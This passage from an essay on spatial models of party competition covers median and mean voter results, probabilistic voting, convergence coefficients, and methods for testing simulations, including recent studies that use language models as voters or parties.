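The simulated figures are all slightly higher than the calculated ones, but within two standard errors. The calculation covers only small steps in or out, so it does not rule out that a party could gain votes with a larger jump. In a normal electorate with about 14 or more parties, for example, a party on the ring would gain votes by jumping to the centre, which may explain the second ring.

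Campbell and Ackland observe that parties on a single ring are less extreme than their own supporters. In a normal electorate, three vote maximisers would stand 0.40 from the centre, while each party's average supporter is 1.04 from it, which is where three Aggregators would settle. Both kinds of party can therefore form a neat triangle, and only its size shows whether they are seeking votes or following their supporters.

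### One peak on each issue, two peaks overall

A survey that measures opinion on one issue at a time can miss polarisation. Suppose half the voters belong to a group centred at (0.9, 0.9) and half to a group centred at (−0.9, −0.9), and opinion within each group is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 on each issue. Opinion on either issue alone has a single peak at zero, but the joint distribution has two peaks, near (0.81, 0.81) and (−0.81, −0.81), and its density at the centre is about 15% lower than at the peaks.

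Campbell and Ackland's two-peaked electorate is of this type. For groups centred at (m, m) and (−m, −m), each with standard deviation σ, the effect occurs only if m is between about 0.71σ and σ. (Their article gives m = 0.3 and σ = 1 as an example, but those values produce only one peak.)

Two parties both went to the centre, where there is no peak. The electorate is symmetric, so every line through the centre divides it in half, and a party at the centre beats a party at either peak. Four parties split evenly between the peaks, though in some runs three gathered at one peak before one left for the other. Six parties split three and three. Two parties at the same peak took the same position, as two parties on a line do, while a group of three spread out around its peak.

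*Why our politicians aren't Median* (Halberstadt, 2024) gives a simpler example with two yes-or-no issues. Forty per cent of voters want yes on both, 40% want no on both, and 20% want yes on the first and no on the second. A majority therefore wants yes on the first issue, and a different majority wants no on the second. But if four candidates offer the four possible combinations, the one who matches both majorities gets 20% and comes third. Halberstadt takes this as a basic reason why politicians are not at the median. However, a comment on the post points out that if there are only two candidates and everyone votes for the closer one, both should choose the combination that came third, because it beats either of the more popular combinations by 60% to 40%. Correlated opinions therefore separate parties only in combination with another factor, such as a third candidate or abstention.

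With a very large number of candidates, the centre no longer has a special status. *Equilibria in Large Position-Optimization Games* (2026) proves that, with enough candidates, every equilibrium in which candidates choose definite positions has at least one candidate at each voter's ideal point.

### Voters who might choose the farther party

All these results assume that a voter always supports the nearest party, even if the next one is only slightly farther away. In probabilistic voting, she is more likely to choose a nearer party but is not certain to. Bärbel Stadler (2000), in *Abstention in Dynamical Models of Spatial Voting*, justifies this by arguing that voters in mass elections are not completely informed. As one of two parties becomes more attractive to a voter, her probability of choosing it rises along a smooth S-shaped curve instead of jumping from 0 to 1.

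The usual version is the logit rule. A voter at x chooses party j, which stands at zⱼ, with probability

pⱼ(x) = e^(−b(x − zⱼ)²) / Σₖ e^(−b(x − zₖ)²),

where the sum covers all the parties and b measures how sensitive voters are to distance. With parties at −0.5 and +1 and b = 0.5, a voter at zero has a 59% chance of choosing the nearer party. If b is zero she chooses at random, and as b grows she comes closer to choosing the nearer party every time.

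Hinich (1977), in *Equilibrium in spatial voting*, argued that the median result is an artifact of the assumption that voters choose with certainty. Suppose two parties share a position and one moves slightly to the right. If voters always choose the nearer party, the party that moved wins every voter to its right and loses every voter to its left, however far away they are. The median is therefore the only shared position from which neither party can gain by moving.

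Under the logit rule, a small step to the right makes each voter on the party's right more likely to support it and each voter on its left less likely. The change is proportional to the voter's distance from the party, so a voter two units away counts twice as much as a voter one unit away. The party therefore gains by stepping toward the mean of the voters' positions, and the mean is the only position from which it has no reason to take a small step.

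When there are several issues, the same reasoning applies to each one separately. With two issues, a finite sample of voters always has a mean position, but there is almost never a position that no other can beat in a majority vote. *Negative Representation and Instability in Democratic Elections* (2018) notes that probabilistic voting can often restore an equilibrium in several dimensions, because votes then change smoothly as candidates move.

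*Political Equilibrium in Representative Democracy* (1989) makes the stronger claim that even the slightest preferences for the candidates themselves rule out an equilibrium anywhere near the median. Under the logit rule, this cannot be true for every electorate, because when voters are normally distributed, the median and the mean coincide, and two equally popular parties can be in equilibrium there.

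### How many parties can rest at the mean

The mean is the only shared position from which no party gains by a tiny step, but a slightly larger step does not necessarily lose votes. Suppose n equally popular parties stand at the mean, zero, on a single line, so each has a share of 1/n. Let s² be the variance of voters' opinions, and suppose one party moves to d.

1. For a voter at x, the party's attractiveness changes by u = −b(x − d)² + bx² = 2bxd − bd².
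2. Her probability of choosing it was ρ = 1/n. For a small u, the logit rule changes it by about ρ(1 − ρ)[u + ½(1 − 2ρ)u²].
3. Averaged over all voters, u is −bd², because the average of x is zero. The average of u² is about 4b²s²d².
4. The party's share therefore changes by about ρ(1 − ρ)bd² × [2b(1 − 2/n)s² − 1].

The move loses votes if the expression in square brackets is negative, so the parties can rest at the mean if

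2b(1 − 2/n)s² < 1.

The −1 in the brackets represents the loss of support from moving away from the average voter. The other term represents a gain that arises because the S-curve bends upwards below 50%. A party with less than half the vote therefore gains more support from voters it approaches than it loses from voters it moves away from. With two parties, each has exactly half the vote, where the curve is straight, so the gain disappears.

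For a standard normal electorate, s² is 1 and the limits on b are:

| Number of parties | b must be below | Chance, at that limit, of choosing a party at one's own position over one a standard deviation away |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | No limit | |
| 3 | 1.5 | 82% |
| 4 | 1.0 | 73% |
| 5 | 0.83 | 70% |
| 10 | 0.63 | 65% |
| Very many | 0.5 | 62% |

The last column compares only two parties, to show how sensitive voters are to distance. Three parties can share the centre if voters are fairly insensitive to distance, but not in any electorate where voters always choose the nearest party. Any number can share it if b is below 0.5. Three parties may therefore still spread out when a modeller adds a little randomness to voters' choices, and as many as eight may converge when the modeller adds a lot. Stadler's *Adaptive Platform Dynamics in Multi-Party Spatial Voting* reaches the same conclusion for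 parties that adjust gradually. With more than two parties, their shared resting point becomes unstable if voters respond strongly enough to small differences.

### When some parties are more popular

The condition is a special case of a theorem that Schofield (2007) proved in *The Mean Voter Theorem*. It allows parties to differ in valence, their appeal apart from policy. If λⱼ is the valence of party j, the logit rule adds it to the party's attractiveness for every voter. When all the parties stand at the mean, the least popular one, party 1, has a vote share of

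ρ₁ = 1 / (1 + Σ e^(λₖ − λ₁)),

where the sum covers the other parties. Schofield, Claassen and colleagues (2010), in *Application of a Theorem in Stochastic Models of Elections*, define a convergence coefficient,

c = 2b(1 − 2ρ₁)σ²,

where σ² is the sum of the variances on all the issues. With equal valences and a single issue, this is the expression derived above. With w issues, c must be below w for all the parties to rest at the mean, and with two issues it is enough for c to be below 1. The gap between the two limits arises because the condition has to hold in every direction. If the total is below 1, the variance in each direction is small enough. If it is above w, the variance in at least one direction is too large.

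The least popular party leaves the mean first, because it has the smallest share and so the most to gain from the bend in the S-curve. This can happen even with two parties. If one leads by 0.84 in valence, the other gets 30% of the vote when both are at the mean. If voters' positions lie on a single line with a variance of 1, the weaker party stays at the mean only if b is below 1.25. *The Mean Voter Theorem* finds that when the condition fails, unpopular parties have to take positions far from the centre.

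Schofield and colleagues estimated a valence gap of 0.84 between Barack Obama and John McCain in the 2008 US presidential election, using a survey of 788 voters and two policy dimensions, economic and social. They put b at 0.85 and the total variance at 1.63, so c was about 1.1, between the two limits. They therefore checked each direction separately and found that McCain would have lost votes by moving away from the mean in any direction.

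The model therefore predicted that both candidates would stand at the mean, but the survey placed Obama about 0.8 from it and McCain about 0.7. Schofield and colleagues attribute the difference to party activists. This is plausible, but they measured the pull of activists as the distance that the rest of the model did not explain, so their measure would also include the effect of anything else the model omits.

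Gallego and Schofield (2013), in *The Convergence Coefficient across Political Systems*, report that c was 0.38 and 0.45 for the US elections of 2000 and 2004 and 0.84 for the British election of 2005, but significantly above 2 in Israel, Poland and Turkey, which use proportional representation. They conclude that proportional systems push parties away from the centre much more strongly. Part of the contrast follows from the formula for c. In a two-party contest the weaker party's share is usually not far below half, which makes 1 − 2ρ₁ small, whereas a country with many parties is bound to have some with small shares, which makes 1 − 2ρ₁ larger.

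### Getting there by small steps

The condition shows when parties already at the mean would stay there, but not whether parties that start elsewhere would reach it. In Miller and Stadler's model, two parties adapt gradually, each moving in whichever direction gains votes fastest, and they reach the strength-weighted mean from any starting positions.

Under the logit rule, each voter pulls each party towards her with a force proportional to her strength of feeling, her distance from the party and p(1 − p), where p is her probability of choosing that party. With only two parties, p(1 − p) is the same for both, because p for one is 1 − p for the other. Every voter therefore pulls harder on the party farther from her, and the gap between the parties always shrinks. Once the parties meet, p is one half for every voter, and the pulls balance at the mean of the voters' positions, weighted by strength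 of feeling.

Suppose two thirds of voters stand at 0 with a strength of feeling of 1, and the rest stand at 3 with a strength of 2. The median is 0, the ordinary mean is 1 and the strength-weighted mean is 1.5. Both parties would stay at 0 if voters always picked the nearer one, because strength of feeling does not change that choice on a single issue. If voters chose probabilistically, both parties would move to 1.5.

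Miller and Stadler found that the result still holds if a voter's view of one issue depends in a simple way on another. If the dependence is more complicated, parties can settle at any of several positions, or perhaps circle forever. A later version, *The dynamics of locally adaptive parties*, describes the result as apparently robust to many variations.

Abstention can overturn this result. Stadler let voters in a standard normal electorate turn out with probability e^(−kz²), where z is their distance from the party. If k is below 0.25, the mean is stable however sensitive voters are. At k = 0.25, turnout is about 82% when both parties are at the mean. With lower turnout, the parties separate if voters are sensitive enough. At k = 0.5, for example, where turnout is 71%, they separate if the sensitivity b is above 1.

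### Which centre each voting rule supports

Certain voting supports the median and probabilistic voting supports the mean, but the change between them is gradual. Take the exponential electorate, which has its median at 0.69 and its mean at 1, and suppose two equally popular parties stand at the mean. If b = 1, either party would lose votes by moving towards the median. If b = 5, voters almost always choose a party at their own position over one a standard deviation away. A party then loses votes by moving from 1 to 0.98, where it gets 49.98%, but gains votes by moving to 0.9, where it gets 50.6%.

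With two parties, a party at the mean therefore gains no votes from very small steps, however sensitive voters are, but larger steps towards the median begin to gain votes as voters become more sensitive. A program that follows the direction of fastest gain, as Miller and Stadler's does, will stop at the mean even when b = 5, but one with the same voters and steps of 0.1 will not. The centre to expect depends on the step size as well as the voting rule, and the difference appears only if the electorate is skewed.

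With several issues, two parties converge on a single position under certain voting, where everyone chooses the nearest party, only if the electorate is symmetric enough to satisfy Plott's condition. Otherwise they keep moving within a small region. Under probabilistic voting, they converge on the mean of the voters' positions in any electorate, provided that everyone votes and the parties are equally popular and move in small steps. When a third party enters, no shared position is stable under certain voting, and the mean is stable under probabilistic voting only if voters are not too sensitive to distance.

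## How to test a simulation against the benchmark

A simulation with any randomness will rarely put both parties exactly on the median. To claim that they converged, a modeller therefore has to decide how close to the median counts as convergence, and how far apart the parties would have been without competing for votes. Small measurement choices, such as the point from which she measures distance, can reverse the conclusion.

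### Measuring from the right centre

When a program draws N voters from the standard normal distribution, the sample median varies around zero with a standard deviation of about 1.25/√N, which is 0.12 for 101 voters and 0.04 for 1,001. The general formula is 1/(2f√N), where f is the density of voters at the median, so the sample median is least reliable in electorates with few people near the median.

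Vote-seeking parties respond to the voters in the simulation, not to the distribution those voters were drawn from. Two parties standing exactly on the median of 101 voters would be about 0.10 from zero on average, and a modeller who measured from zero would wrongly think they had stopped short of the median. Measuring from the median of each run's voters removes this error.

The usual measure of spread, "eccentricity", has a different weakness, because it is the parties' average distance from the mean voter, not the median. Laver's code and Lehrer and Schumacher both use it. The two distances are the same in a symmetric electorate, but Laver's program has a button that creates two groups of voters, the larger with between half and two thirds of the total. Suppose the groups are centred at −1 and +1 on a single line, each with a standard deviation of 0.5, and the left-hand group has 60% of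 the voters. The mean is then −0.20 and the median −0.52. Two parties that were both at the median would have an eccentricity of 0.32, the same as two parties 0.32 to either side of the mean voter.

### Two numbers for each run

If k parties stand at x₁ to xₖ and the sample median is m, the modeller should record

- the mean position, (1/k) Σ xⱼ − m;
- the spread, (1/k) Σ |xⱼ − m|.

A spread near zero guarantees a mean near zero, but a larger spread is hard to interpret without the mean. Two parties at −0.25 and +0.25 have a spread of 0.25, and so do two parties that are both at +0.25. The mean is zero in the first case and 0.25 in the second, where the parties have converged on the wrong position, as may happen if they cannot pass each other.

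A test should report the winner's position separately from the positions of all the parties, as *Party Competition with Costly Voting* does for eccentricity. The paper also gives a reason not to pool contests with different numbers of parties. Making voting costly pushed Hunters, which repeat any move that gains votes, away from the centre when few of them competed and towards it when many did. An average over all the contests could have hidden both effects.

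### What counts as one observation

Each run is one independent observation. Successive rounds are too similar to count separately, and the parties in a run are not independent because they respond to one another. Forty runs of a two-party contest therefore give 40 observations, not 80, however many rounds each run has.

In a symmetrical program the expected mean position is zero from the first round, but the early spread is usually large because randomly placed parties tend to start far apart. The modeller should therefore discard the rounds in which the starting positions still affect the spread. To find the cut-off, she can do pilot runs from very different starts, such as both parties at −2, both at +2, and one at each end, and average the spread in each round over the runs from each start. The three averages should eventually merge, and she can discard the rounds before that. She should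 fix the cut-off before the main runs so that she can't choose one that gives the result she wants.

Some programs need a longer wait. Every run of Laver's code begins with one party and adds others later, so the earliest rounds are not multiparty contests. In *Party competition Ch8*, the "replicator dynamics" that allocate decision rules to new parties start only after a "burn in" period, and the modeller should not count results from before then. According to the notes for the next chapter on Modeling Commons, adding more rules increases the time needed to "map out" the steady state, the long-run distribution of results that no longer depends on the start.

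Lehrer and Schumacher follow Laver and Sergenti in treating the simulation as a Markov chain, a process whose next state depends only on its present state and chance. They run the simulation 500 times for each combination of settings, using different random numbers each time, discard the early rounds and average over the runs. They then check that the data come from the steady state and that more runs would not change the average much. Both checks are necessary because 500 runs that all stopped too early could give similar but wrong results.

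A common diagnostic for the steady state is R-hat, which the statisticians Andrew Gelman and Donald Rubin introduced in 1992. It is roughly

√(1 + B/W),

where B is the variance of the runs' averages and W is the typical variance within a run. If the runs have forgotten where they started, they all wander over the same range and R-hat is close to 1. Analysts long accepted values below 1.1, and many now prefer 1.01.

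R-hat also detects when parties have stopped moving but hold different positions in different runs. Stickers never move, so their positions have no variance within a run, and R-hat is infinite if their starting positions differ between runs. R-hat is also infinite for three Aggregators in an electorate with two separate groups once they stop moving, because some runs end with two parties on the left and others with two on the right.

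### Why "not significantly different from zero" is not enough

A mean position that is not significantly different from zero over ten runs does not show that the parties are at the centre. Two Aggregators at ±0.80 would pass this test every time, because their positions average to zero.

Ten runs may also be too few to detect an error. If the program draws four Stickers from a normal electorate, their mean position has a standard deviation of 0.5 between runs, and a 95% confidence interval from ten runs extends about 0.36 on either side of the estimate. A program that placed every party 0.3 too far to the right would therefore pass more often than not.

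In an equivalence test, the modeller states a margin, such as 0.1, and assumes that the parties are farther from the centre than that unless the data show otherwise. For the mean position, she checks that the whole 90% confidence interval lies between −0.1 and +0.1, which is equivalent to making two one-sided tests at the 5% level. The spread cannot be negative, so only the upper end of its interval has to be below 0.1. Having too few runs therefore makes a finding of convergence less likely. The modeller would need about 215 runs of the four Stickers for an 80% chance of showing that their expected mean is within 0.1 of zero.

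The margin is more useful if it corresponds to a known difference in votes. In the normal electorate, a party 0.1 from the median wins 48.0% against a rival at the median, so a margin of 0.1 allows positions that lose by up to four points. The margin also has to be larger than any distance that the program's step size forces on the parties.

The two kinds of test give different results for Campbell and Ackland's two parties, whose spread was 0.068 on a line from −1 to 1, with a standard error of 0.005. The spread is more than 13 standard errors from zero, so an ordinary test would reject convergence, but the upper limit of the interval is about 0.076, so an equivalence test with a margin of 0.1 would accept it. When the parties could not pass each other, the spread was 0.09 with a standard error of 0.01. The upper limit was then about 0.106, slightly above the margin, so the equivalence test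 would not accept convergence.

### A worked example

Suppose the modeller wants to know whether two vote-seeking parties converge when they search by trial and error among 101 voters.

1. She sets a margin of 0.1 for both the mean position and the spread.
2. In pilot runs, the average spreads from her three pairs of starting positions merge after about 200 rounds. She decides to discard the first 500.
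3. She makes 100 runs of 1,500 rounds, each with new voters from the standard normal distribution and random starting positions.
4. In each of the 1,000 rounds that she keeps, she subtracts that run's median from both parties' positions. She then averages over the rounds, which leaves one mean and one spread for each run.

The results might look like this:

| Measure | Average of 100 runs | Standard deviation between runs | 90% confidence interval |
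|---|---|---|---|
| Mean position, from each run's median | 0.001 | 0.010 | −0.001 to 0.003 |
| Spread, from each run's median | 0.060 | 0.006 | 0.059 to 0.061 |
| Spread, from zero | 0.116 | 0.061 | 0.106 to 0.126 |

When she measures positions from each run's own median, both intervals are well inside the margin, so she can report convergence to within 0.1. The last row shows the same runs measured from zero. The median of 101 voters strays so far from zero that the spread exceeds the margin, and from that row she would have concluded that the parties stayed apart.

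She would also have been wrong to treat the 100,000 rounds as independent observations. If the mean position varied by about 0.05 from round to round, she would have calculated a standard error of less than 0.0002 instead of 0.001. The harmless average of 0.001 would have looked like a bias of about six standard errors, and she might have spent a week looking for a fault that did not exist.

### What other parties would have done

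A spread of 0.060 is easier to judge next to the figures for parties that were not seeking votes. With two parties in a large normal electorate, the expected mean position is zero in every row of this table, but the other measures differ:

| Parties | Spread | Gap between the parties | Standard deviation of the mean position between runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vote-seekers at the median | 0 | 0 | 0 |
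| Aggregators at rest | 0.80 | 1.60 | 0 |
| Stickers placed where random voters stand | 0.80 | 1.13 | 0.71 |
| Stickers placed at random between −2 and +2 | 1.00 | 1.33 | 0.82 |

Aggregators and Stickers can have the same spread because the average voter in a normal electorate is also 0.80 from the centre. A modeller who recorded only the spread could not tell whether the parties had adapted to their supporters or had never moved.

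The average distance from the centre under random placement depends on the policy space. On a line from −1 to 1, it is 0.5. On the matching square, it is (√2 + ln(1 + √2))/3, or about 0.765, because much of the square's area is near its edges and corners. A spread of 0.5 therefore matches random placement on the line but is about a third below it on the square. The method of placement matters too. Laver's code picks a random direction and then a random distance of up to three standard deviations, which puts new parties 1.5 from the centre on average. Parties scattered evenly over a disc of that radius would average 2.

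The parties' own rule may also imply a resting point, which is a better benchmark than the median if the program has no vote-seekers. If two Aggregators both end up at zero, the program probably has an error, even though the result matches the Hotelling-Downs prediction. The modeller can use the same equivalence test with a target of 0.80, checking that the interval for the spread lies between 0.70 and 0.90. *Replicating Electoral Success* proves that candidates who copy earlier winners converge only if no more than four compete in each election, so that result is the benchmark for them.

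### Why exploring parties stay slightly apart

Parties that experiment will not stay exactly at the median, even if nothing else keeps them away from it. In Campbell and Ackland's program, a party sometimes accepts a move that loses votes, with a probability that depends on the volatility T. Suppose one party stays at zero in the normal electorate while the other explores.

1. At a small distance x from zero, the exploring party wins a share of about 0.5 − 0.2x.
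2. Under the program's acceptance rule, the time it spends at each position is proportional to e^(V/T), where V is its share there. This makes the time proportional to e^(−0.2x/T).
3. Its average distance from zero is therefore T/0.2, or 5T.

If T is 0.01, the party accepts a one-point loss 37% of the time and is 0.05 from the median on average. The median is still its best position, but many nearby positions are almost as good.

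When both parties explore, the size of their trial shifts also matters. If one party moves to the right of the median, its rival gains votes by moving next to it, and so leaves the median too. The program may also accept a large shift that overshoots the median if it beats the party's current position. Campbell and Ackland draw shifts with a standard deviation of about 0.14, so their two-party spread is only about half a typical shift.

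The modeller can check whether exploration explains a small spread by halving both T and the size of the trial shifts. Near the median, the votes at stake are roughly proportional to distance, so the spread should also fall by about half. If it levels off, something else is keeping the parties apart. With smaller steps, the starting positions affect the results for longer, so she should also discard more of the early rounds.

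### Using a skewed electorate

None of these checks shows that the parties were looking for the median, because the median, mean and mode of a normal electorate are all at the same point. They differ in the exponential electorate, where the median is 0.69, the mean is 1 and the mode is 0.

Two parties competing for a majority should meet near 0.69, since the result Wolf and Meir state holds for any continuous distribution. Even with only 101 voters, a single run is usually enough to distinguish the median from the mean, since the gap between them is about 0.31, give or take 0.08. In a normal sample of the same size, they typically differ by only about 0.08, in either direction.

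For this check, everyone should vote for the nearest party. Abstention can move the point where two margin-maximising parties meet from 0.69 to 0.44, and probabilistic voting can move it to 1, so a result other than 0.69 is hard to interpret if the modeller has changed several assumptions at once.

### When the voters are language models

Some recent simulations replace the voters' fixed rule with a language model, an AI system that generates text. The program gives the model a description of a voter and the candidates, and the model returns a choice. This lets voters weigh religion, scandals or the economy, but the modeller no longer writes the voting rule, so they cannot assume that a voter supports the nearest party.

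*PoliticalSim* (Onami, Takayanagi and colleagues, 2026) comes close to the setting of the median voter theorem. Its hypothetical elections have 100 language-model voters and seven parties on a single policy scale, with ten runs for each model. The voters choose once in a poll, see the totals and then vote again. The parties' positions are fixed, so the simulation cannot test convergence. It can show how votes respond to different electoral systems, although the instructions to voters also differ between systems. The plurality instructions discuss wasted votes and name the likely winners, while the proportional representation instructions name none. As Onami and colleagues acknowledge, the comparison therefore combines the effect of this guidance with that of the poll.

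Before judging simulated parties, a modeller needs to know whether the simulated voters are realistic. Kang (2026), in *Diagnosing Korean-Language LLM Political Bias via Census-Grounded Agent Simulation*, built 5,000 voters from South Korean census and survey data and compared their choices with actual election results. In the 2017 presidential election, Ahn Cheol-soo, a third-party candidate usually described as a centrist, won 21.4% of the vote. In the simulation he got 0.9%, while Moon Jae-in, who won the real election with 41.1%, got 71.3%.

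The 95% confidence interval for Ahn's simulated share ran from 0.6% to 1.1%. Such an interval reflects only the sampling of voters. Because one model made all the choices, sampling more voters would have narrowed the interval without correcting the model's error.

When Kang reworded the description of the election, Ahn's share rose to 18.8%. This is encouraging for forecasters but a problem for anyone testing a theory of party positions. With the original wording, a third party might have won few votes wherever it stood, so its movements would have revealed little about competition over policy. The reasons for Ahn's low share under that wording also differed between models. Ahn hardly ever appeared in one model's explanations of its choices. Ahn appeared in about 11% of another's, but only 7% of those mentions led to a vote for Ahn.

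Such errors can also affect two-party contests. With a plain prompt, 97% of the moderate voters in Kang's simulation chose the progressive candidate, which fell to 59% after changes to the prompt. If moderates support one party almost regardless of policy, that party can move away from them and lose few of their votes, so the argument for convergence fails. The direction of the bias also depends on the model. For the 2025 presidential election, one model overstated the progressive vote by 11.8 points, while another erred by 17.2 points in the conservative direction. The same parties might therefore drift to different sides of the centre with different models. Kang's study and the one by Onami and colleagues both used fairly small models, and larger ones may do better.

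Party names can also distort choices. Miyazaki and Hall (2026) gave five models 36,300 invented voter profiles during Japan's 2026 general election and asked which party each voter should support. Policy views affected the recommendations far more than age, sex or other personal details, as a spatial model would predict. But for left-leaning profiles, all five models settled on the Japanese Communist Party, although other parties held similar positions. Miyazaki and Hall attribute this to the party's open website and newspaper, which the models could read freely. The study tested recommendations from chatbots with web search, not simulated votes, but a simulation that uses real party names could have a similar problem. Onami and colleagues replace the names with anonymous labels.

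A modeller can test the voters directly by showing each one pairs of platforms at known positions, swapping their order and labels, and recording how often the voter picks the closer one. *Do Large Language Model Voters Strategize?* (2026) uses a similar design for tactical voting, with elections so small that a program can list every possible ballot and identify the best ones. Spatial voting is simpler to check because the correct choice is the nearest party. The result also affects which benchmark to use. The parties should meet at the median if voters nearly always choose the closer platform, but if voters often choose the farther one, parties that move in small steps should meet at the mean.

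### When the parties are language models

No published study seems to have let language-model parties choose positions on a policy line and then compared them with the median. The closest is probably *LLM Economist*, in which Karten, Li and colleagues (2025) simulate 100 workers and a planner that sets income tax rates. In one version, the workers vote at the end of each tax year to keep the planner or replace it with a challenger, and the candidates write their own platforms.

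This is competition over policy, but a poor test of the median voter theorem. A tax schedule has seven rates, so there may be no unbeatable platform, and the planner's stated goal is social welfare, not votes. A version with a single flat rate would be a better test. The modeller could calculate each worker's preferred rate, check that preferences are single-peaked, and measure how far the candidates' proposals are from the median preferred rate.

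In two other simulations, candidates differ in character and promises but have no positions on a policy line, so their distance from the median voter can't be measured. In *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (2026), agents elect a manager every five rounds after hearing speeches and receiving private offers. In *Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership* (2026), groups elect leaders to help them manage a shared problem, and usually choose those whose profiles favour rewarding the group.

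In the missing experiment, unlike in tests of Hunters and Aggregators, a party may move to the centre because the median voter theorem is almost certainly in the language model's training text. The skewed electorate helps reveal this, because a party that only repeats the textbook advice might choose the middle of the scale or the average opinion, while one that learns from election results should end up near 0.69. The modeller could also describe the contest as something other than an election, such as two shops with fixed prices choosing locations on a street.

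The cost should be manageable. Kang's simulation cost about $0.25 for 5,000 votes. At that price, 100 runs with 101 voters and 1,000 rounds each would cost about $500, not counting the parties' own decisions. But if all the runs use the same model, they are independent observations only of that model's behaviour. To generalise about language-model parties, the modeller would have to treat each model as one observation, and four models would be a very small sample.
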